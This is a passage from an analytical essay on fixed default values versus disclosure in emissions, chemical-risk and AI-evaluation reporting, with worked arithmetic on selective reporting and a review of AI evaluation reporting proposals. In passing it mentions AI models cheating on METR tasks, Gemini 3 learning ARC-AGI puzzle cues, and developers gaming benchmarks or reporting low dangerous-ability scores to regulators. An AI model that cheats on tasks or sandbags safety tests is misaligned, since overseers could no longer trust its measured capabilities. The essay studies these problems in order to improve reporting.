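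Some of the defaults are based on a stricter figure than the average. According to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, the Commission could use the 90th percentile, a value that nine-tenths of the data points don't exceed, when it had more than 30 data points for a product from one country. It did so only if the result was higher than the Joint Research Centre's original default and the country supplied more than 3% of imports.

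Some goods contain materials made elsewhere, and a manufacturer could otherwise avoid a high default by claiming not to know where a material came from. So the Commission requires the importer in that case to use the default of the country with the highest emissions for that material.

A table covering so many products and countries is easy to get wrong. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) corrected transcription mistakes that officials had made while compiling the tables in a hurry. Some values for stainless steel from Taiwan were wrong. Others were missing, including those for certain ferro-alloys from Albania and Zambia, so importers had to use a general default at least as high as the missing value. The corrections apply retroactively. To avoid rounding errors, the Commission also deleted the columns of marked-up values, and the levy's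 electronic registry now calculates them. The Commission must revise both the defaults and the mark-ups by December 2027.

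## Whether to fix a value or only disclose it

When nobody has measured a quantity, a rule-maker can prescribe a number to use, as the European Commission does for the emissions of imported steel. Or it can let the reporting party choose the number and require it to publish that choice. Chemical regulators and carbon accountants often prescribe numbers, while the main proposals for reporting on AI tests are only to disclose the number chosen.

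### How the defaults compare

The defaults in the table differ on all four of the questions that decide how far to trust one.

| Default | Who sets it | Which way it errs | Who may override it | Who revises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback compute threshold (EU AI Act) | European Commission | Usually too strict for a company that modifies a model | That company, with a reasonable estimate | The Commission, by changing the main thresholds |
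| Zero for a cheating attempt (time horizons) | METR | Probably understates ability | METR, which has published alternatives | METR |
| Human score of 100% (ARC-AGI) | ARC Prize | Overstates what a typical person can do | Nobody, though ARC Prize also publishes data on typical players | ARC Prize |
| Precautionary safety class | The AI developer | Towards caution | The developer, on evidence it finds sufficient | The developer |
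| Straight line and tenfold factors (toxic chemicals) | EPA, and Congress for children | Usually overstates risk | EPA, with data on the chemical | EPA, and Congress for children |
| Share of wood harvested unsustainably, before 2025 (cookstove credits) | United Nations scheme | Overstated savings | The project, by choosing another permitted method | The scheme's board |
| Marked-up emissions (EU border levy) | European Commission | Too high for clean plants, too low for the dirtiest | The importer, with verified data | The Commission, by December 2027 |

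The border levy's default values and the AI Act's fallback usually work against the party that relies on them, which gives it a reason to find the true figure. The old cookstove values discouraged measurement, because a project that measured its wood supply would usually have lost credits. Public bodies with no stake in any one importer or project set the values in both carbon schemes, so independence alone does not ensure that a default encourages measurement. In these two schemes, it mattered more whether the value erred for or against the party using it.

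How long a default value lasts depends largely on who sets it. An importer who dislikes the mark-up on default values in the EU's carbon border levy has to persuade the European Commission to change it. AI developers wrote their precautionary safety rules themselves, against their own commercial interest, and can relax them again. Anthropic lengthened its retesting interval from three months to six, and later rewrote the whole policy. It may have had good reasons both times, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a change is justified or just convenient when the company that follows the rule also writes it.

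METR and ARC Prize neither regulate AI developers nor sell models. Their defaults tend to make AI look less capable, which hurts a developer advertising a model and helps one arguing that a model is harmless.

No row of the table shows a reporting party openly setting a default in its own favour, probably because nobody would call such a number a default. It would appear in the report as an assumption. The 60 minutes for the bookkeeping task would be an example if the vendor had written the table. Disclosure rules are mostly aimed at such assumptions.

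### When the reporter chooses which measurements to publish

Even an accurate default can produce exaggerated reports if the reporting party decides when to override it. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150, a higher number makes the reporter look better, and the default is the true mean, 100. Each reporter knows its own value and publishes a measurement only if it is above the default. Reporters at 50 and 100 use the default and those at 150 publish their measurement, so the mean reported value is about 117 instead of 100.

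Nobody has lied, and every published measurement is correct. If x is the true value and D the default, each reporter uses whichever is larger:

max(x, D) = x + max(D − x, 0)

The last term is what a reporter below the default gains by not publishing. Its average over all reporters is the exaggeration, here (50 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 17. With a default of 150, the exaggeration would be (100 + 50 + 0) / 3, or 50. With a default of 50, nobody is below the default, so the term is zero. Everyone above 50 gains by publishing, and the mean returns to 100.

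A default set at the true average is therefore safe only if users can't opt out of it selectively. The IPCC's emission factors, which are meant to be best guesses, would have this weakness if countries switched to a better method only where it lowered their reported emissions.

Random error adds to the problem. Suppose that every reporter's true value is 100, the default is 100, and a measurement comes out at 90 or 110 with equal probability. Reporters who publish only results above the default will report 110 half the time and use the default the other half, for a mean of 105. A low default doesn't help if they can measure more than once. With a default of 50 and two measurements each, the better result is 110 three times out of four and 90 otherwise, so the mean is again 105.

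AI developers have many chances to do this, because they can often repeat a test or run it on several versions of a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It cites research that found companies testing several variants of a model to fit particular benchmarks, and a case of companies comparing their models with rivals' outdated scores. Both examples come from general tests of ability, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that the same could happen in safety testing.

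On a test of dangerous ability, the average would shift in the other direction, since developers want low scores. If they publish only the measurements below the default of 100, the results are 50, 100 and 100, with a mean of about 83. The same developers could then report an average ability of 117 to customers and 83 to regulators for the same models.

### What readers can infer from silence

Economists have described conditions under which selective reporting fails because readers assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. They know the seller has counted them, and they can check any claim afterwards at no cost. The seller can make vague claims but cannot lie.

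If a seller promises at least six apples on a box's label, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. They conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the exact number, even when it is low. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again.

With the three values above, reporters at 150 publish first. Readers then know that a silent reporter is at 50 or 100, which averages 75, so reporters at 100 do better by publishing too. Only those at 50 stay silent, so readers can infer their value. Economists call this **unravelling**. It leads to the same result as a default of 50, but no regulator has to set one because sceptical readers assume that silent reporters are at 50.

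A generous official default gives reporters a respectable reason not to publish a measurement. If the default is 100, a reader who sees "100 (default)" might infer that a reporter who had measured 150 would have published it, and lower their estimate to 75. But an official who has to put the default into a formula must enter 100.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches Grossman's conclusion using a model in which a salesman can report or conceal each of several facts about a product. He makes two conditions explicit: communication costs nothing, and the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. AI reports often meet neither condition.

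Suppose measuring and publishing costs a reporter the equivalent of 30 points. A reporter at 150 still publishes and keeps 120. A reporter at 100 would keep only 70, less than the 75 that readers assume of a silent reporter, so it stays silent. Readers then can't distinguish 50 from 100. Their guess of 75 is right on average, but it undervalues the better reporter and overvalues the worse one. If the cost fell to 20, the reporter at 100 would keep 80 and would publish, and readers could then infer that a silent reporter is at 50.

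Readers also need time and knowledge to understand a disclosure. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could prove his skill only by explaining his research on ulcers, which might take four years of medical training to follow. The doctor may be tempted to claim instead that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients can't check. A developer who has to explain an elaborate test set-up to a busy customer faces much the same problem.

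Unravelling also stops if readers don't know whether a measurement exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers an audience that is unsure of the facts and also of whether the speaker knows them. Say that only half of all reporters have measured, and that whether they did has nothing to do with their true value. Reporters who measured 50 now keep quiet, because they can pass for reporters who never measured. Three-quarters of the silent reporters have no measurement and average 100, and the other quarter are at 50. A rational reader values silence at

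0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 87.5

A reporter with a bad result therefore gains 37.5 points from the reader's doubt. This doubt is common in AI, where a customer who finds no result for a benchmark in a developer's report can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a bad score.

If readers of AI reports penalized omissions, developers would at least publish the facts that are easiest to state, such as the settings they used. *Evaluation Cards* suggests that they often don't. Its database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the database lacks at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' records contained none. Some developers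 may have published their settings in places the database doesn't cover, so these figures may overstate how often settings go undisclosed. Even so, they are evidence that developers lose little by reporting a score without explaining it.

### What the reporting proposals ask for

A good reporting standard can help meet Milgrom's condition that readers detect withholding, because an empty field in a standard form is easier to notice than a missing sentence in a long report. Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a developer must either give results for important variations in the test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state explicitly that it didn't test any. A developer that uses an AI model to grade answers must also say whether anyone checked the grading. If developers are honest, readers no longer have to guess whether a measurement exists.

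The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can earn up to one point on each. For a human baseline, the developer has to describe the people who took the test, how it recruited them, how they scored and how their test differed from the model's. It must put this in its own report, even if the benchmark's designers have already published it. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. A developer could still report ARC Prize's human score of 100%, but it would have to explain how ARC Prize arrived at that score.

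McCaslin and colleagues generally leave the choice of statistics to the evaluator. Their sample texts contain numbers, such as a novice score of 60%, below which a model counts as lacking a dangerous ability. These numbers illustrate good reporting and aren't meant for other developers to copy. The grade covers only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a badly flawed test.

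Barnett and Thiergart propose a heavier penalty for a poor answer, which is to halt development. Their proposal fixes that decision in advance but doesn't fix any values. They want a developer's assumptions to hold with "very high probability" and don't say how high. One assumption they list is that a model shows warning signs well before it acquires a dangerous ability, with a large enough gap in training compute for testers to notice. Anthropic's old rule of retesting after every fourfold increase in compute implied that this gap was at least fourfold. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can justify such an assumption yet, because no method can predict how large the gap is or whether there is one.

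The statistical guidance also does not set specific values. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which presents report AI 800-3 from the US institute NIST, rejects a single formula for AI performance. A model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark is a separate quantity from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. NIST wants evaluators to state which quantity they mean and what their statistical model assumes.

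Canada's industry department, ISED, comes closer to prescribing a method. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. But ISED doesn't give a default interval to assume when an evaluator hasn't calculated one. It expects evaluators to use report templates more and wants the templates to stay flexible, because overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

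*Evaluation Cards* is the most permissive of these proposals. It accepts partly completed records on the grounds that people seldom adopt documentation that requires filling in long new forms.

None of the five therefore prescribes a number to use in place of a missing measurement. There also seems to be no general table of default values for AI evaluation comparable to the IPCC's emission factors, although companies may have internal ones. The default numbers that do exist in AI, such as the fallback thresholds in the AI Act, each serve a single purpose. Shared procedures are scarce too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently to the most advanced models. Organisations differ in the attacks they simulate, the number of attempts they allow and how they judge the results.

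Many evaluators don't disclose their assumptions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Eighteen discussed limitations, but only 12 stated any assumptions, and none of those 12 stated them comprehensively enough to get the top score. The two reports on DeepSeek's models stated no assumptions.

A list of assumptions is more useful if it also shows where each one came from. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how developers, benchmarks and customers interact, and rates the assumptions behind one of its main results as calibrated, anchored or stipulated. The delay before private benchmark results become public, for example, is calibrated to the pace of releases at eight AI laboratories and on 20 benchmarks. A parameter for how closely a hidden test resembles the public one is only anchored to related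 findings. A reader who wants to challenge the simulation can start with the stipulated values, which the modellers simply chose.

### Arguments for and against binding values

The best argument for prescribing values is that disclosure alone hasn't made AI results comparable. According to *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in its database have scores from only one party. Where several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. To correct for differences in prompts and settings, readers would need details that are usually missing. A common set-up prevents some of these differences. ARC Prize's Standard harness is useful for this reason, even to people who think it understates what some models can do.

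Binding values also stop reporters from choosing whichever input gives the best result. Under a disclosure rule, a developer can pick the most flattering of several defensible numbers, name it in a footnote and comply in full. The cookstove projects disclosed their inputs and were still over-credited. Someone with the skill and time had to recalculate the credits to expose this, and by then the projects had already generated millions of them.

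People who defend disclosure can reply that nobody could have done the recalculation without those inputs. In AI, outsiders likewise relied on published data to check ARC Prize's human score and METR's treatment of failed attempts. Such errors would be harder to find if a value were binding and nothing were disclosed. Agreement between reports can also make a wrong default look right. If five vendors all use 60 minutes for the bookkeeping task and report speed-ups of about six, a reader may treat their results as five independent pieces of evidence, even though they all rest on the same assumption.

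The pace of change is a more serious objection to binding values in AI than in the older fields. EPA can use the same tenfold factor for decades because the difference between rats and people stays the same. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the best score with the standard set-up rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, so a default based on the March models would have been out of date before a committee had finished consulting the public.

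The objection applies to some numbers in an AI report more than others. McCaslin and colleagues point out that human performance changes less than the best recent model's score, which makes it a better baseline. A standard human time for a task could stay valid for years if the tools people use don't change much. The number of operations per parameter in the formula for training compute should stay valid until the usual design of language models changes. But a margin for weak elicitation depends on the model and the harness, both of which may be replaced within a month.

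If d is the time in which a quantity doubles, a default set correctly today will be wrong by a factor of k after

t = d × log₂ k

METR's time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a default value for the time horizon of the best available model would be wrong by a factor of 1.5 after 77 days and by a factor of nearly seven after a year. By contrast, if better office software cuts the time a bookkeeping task takes by 5% a year, a default for that time would be wrong by a factor of 1.5 after about eight years.

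Fixed test conditions also encourage developers to train for them. Ulurmak and Kurban discuss Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Google's Gemini 3 had evidently learned the colour code of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and a binding harness would give every developer a reason to tune its models to it. This argument has less force against a default human time or emission factor, because training an AI model does not change how long a bookkeeper takes to do a task.

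People may also use a standard number for comparisons it wasn't designed to support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with self-driving cars. California required companies to report their test mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a car stopped driving itself. Companies chose their own routes and conditions, so one that tested on difficult roads could look worse than a competitor that tested on easier ones. The state's motor vehicle department warns that it didn't intend the reports for comparing companies.

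Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that must hold before anyone uses such data to rank systems. It would cover what the data measure, how many opportunities for failure each system had and where the system was operating. This is another disclosure rule, but it ties each number to the claims it can support. A default value needs a similar label. For example, the bookkeeping table's 60 minutes would be labeled as valid only for comparisons between AI systems on the same task.

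No template can make disclosure complete, because some details of a test would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold these details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees them and vouches for them in the report. ISED would also keep a large part of a benchmark's questions secret so that developers can't train on them. In both cases the public has to trust others' judgement, much as it trusts the agency that sets a default.

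### Publishing both results

A reporter could also publish two results side by side, one using the default value and one using the measured value. The bookkeeping company would report a sixfold speed-up based on the standard human time and a threefold speed-up based on the human time it measured itself. Buyers could use the standard figure to compare vendors and the measured one to predict what they would save.

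METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of handling cheating. If it had published only one, readers could not have seen how much the result depended on the default.

ARC Prize's experience is less encouraging. It labelled both harness scores for GPT-6 Astra, but people still compared the higher one with an older model's Standard score. Publishing two numbers lets anyone who repeats the result choose the more convenient one. A rule for paired results must therefore specify which figure to use when comparing models, and that figure should come first in the report.

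For safety claims, a report could give the two figures as the ends of a range, because no single default is conservative both for advertising a model's ability and for arguing that the model is harmless. A regulator worried about dangerous models could start from METR's longest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which counts cheating as success, and ask the developer for evidence that the true figure is lower.

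Paired reporting prevents selective override only if reporters must also publish the measurements they dislike. Under a **symmetrical override rule**, a measurement replaces the default whether it is better or worse. The table uses the true values of 50, 100 and 150 again, but here reporters don't know their own value until they measure it. The gain from measuring is the average improvement over the default, before subtracting the cost of the measurement.

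| Default | Mean reported if reporters may hide bad results | Gain from measuring | Mean reported under the symmetrical rule | Gain from measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 | 17 | 100 (the default, since nobody measures) | 0 |
| 75 | 108 | 33 | 100 | 25 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

With a default of 100, the symmetrical rule removes the exaggeration but also any reason to measure, because a reporter would be paying for a test that is as likely to lose them 50 points as to gain them 50. The default therefore has to be somewhat below the true average. At 75, reporters gain 25 points on average by measuring, so they will do it if the test costs less than that gain is worth to them, and the results are unbiased. If they could hide bad results, the regulator would have to lower the default to 50 to get an unbiased mean. The symmetrical rule thus allows a milder default, which is fairer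 to a small company that can't afford a test.

The weak point is the assumption that reporters don't know their value in advance. A developer can run a cheap private trial, learn that its value is 50 and skip the official measurement. With a default of 75, the mean then goes back up to 108. Registering tests before running them would expose a developer that abandoned one halfway, but not one that ran an unregistered private trial. An outside evaluator with its own access to the model would make such trials less useful, because the developer couldn't decide whether the official test takes place. Where no outsider has that access, a harsher default is safer, because with a default of 50 the developer gains nothing from a private trial.

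A default also needs a review date, which can be estimated roughly from the formula for drift. If users can tolerate an error of a factor of 1.5, a value that doubles every 131 days needs a review about every 11 weeks, which is probably too often for any public body. In that case it is better to disclose the number than to prescribe it. Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to state what would make a finding obsolete, such as substantial further training, a change to the system's components or a new setting for its use. These conditions are a useful addition to a calendar date, and Anthropic's first policy combined the two in its rule for repeating tests.

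A missed review should have a consequence, because otherwise the old value stays in force. A default in an AI report could become stricter each time a review was overdue, much as the mark-up in the EU's border levy rises on a published schedule. Those affected by the stricter default would then need a way to get the overdue review done, similar to the procedure that lets anyone request a revision of the United Nations' cookstove values.
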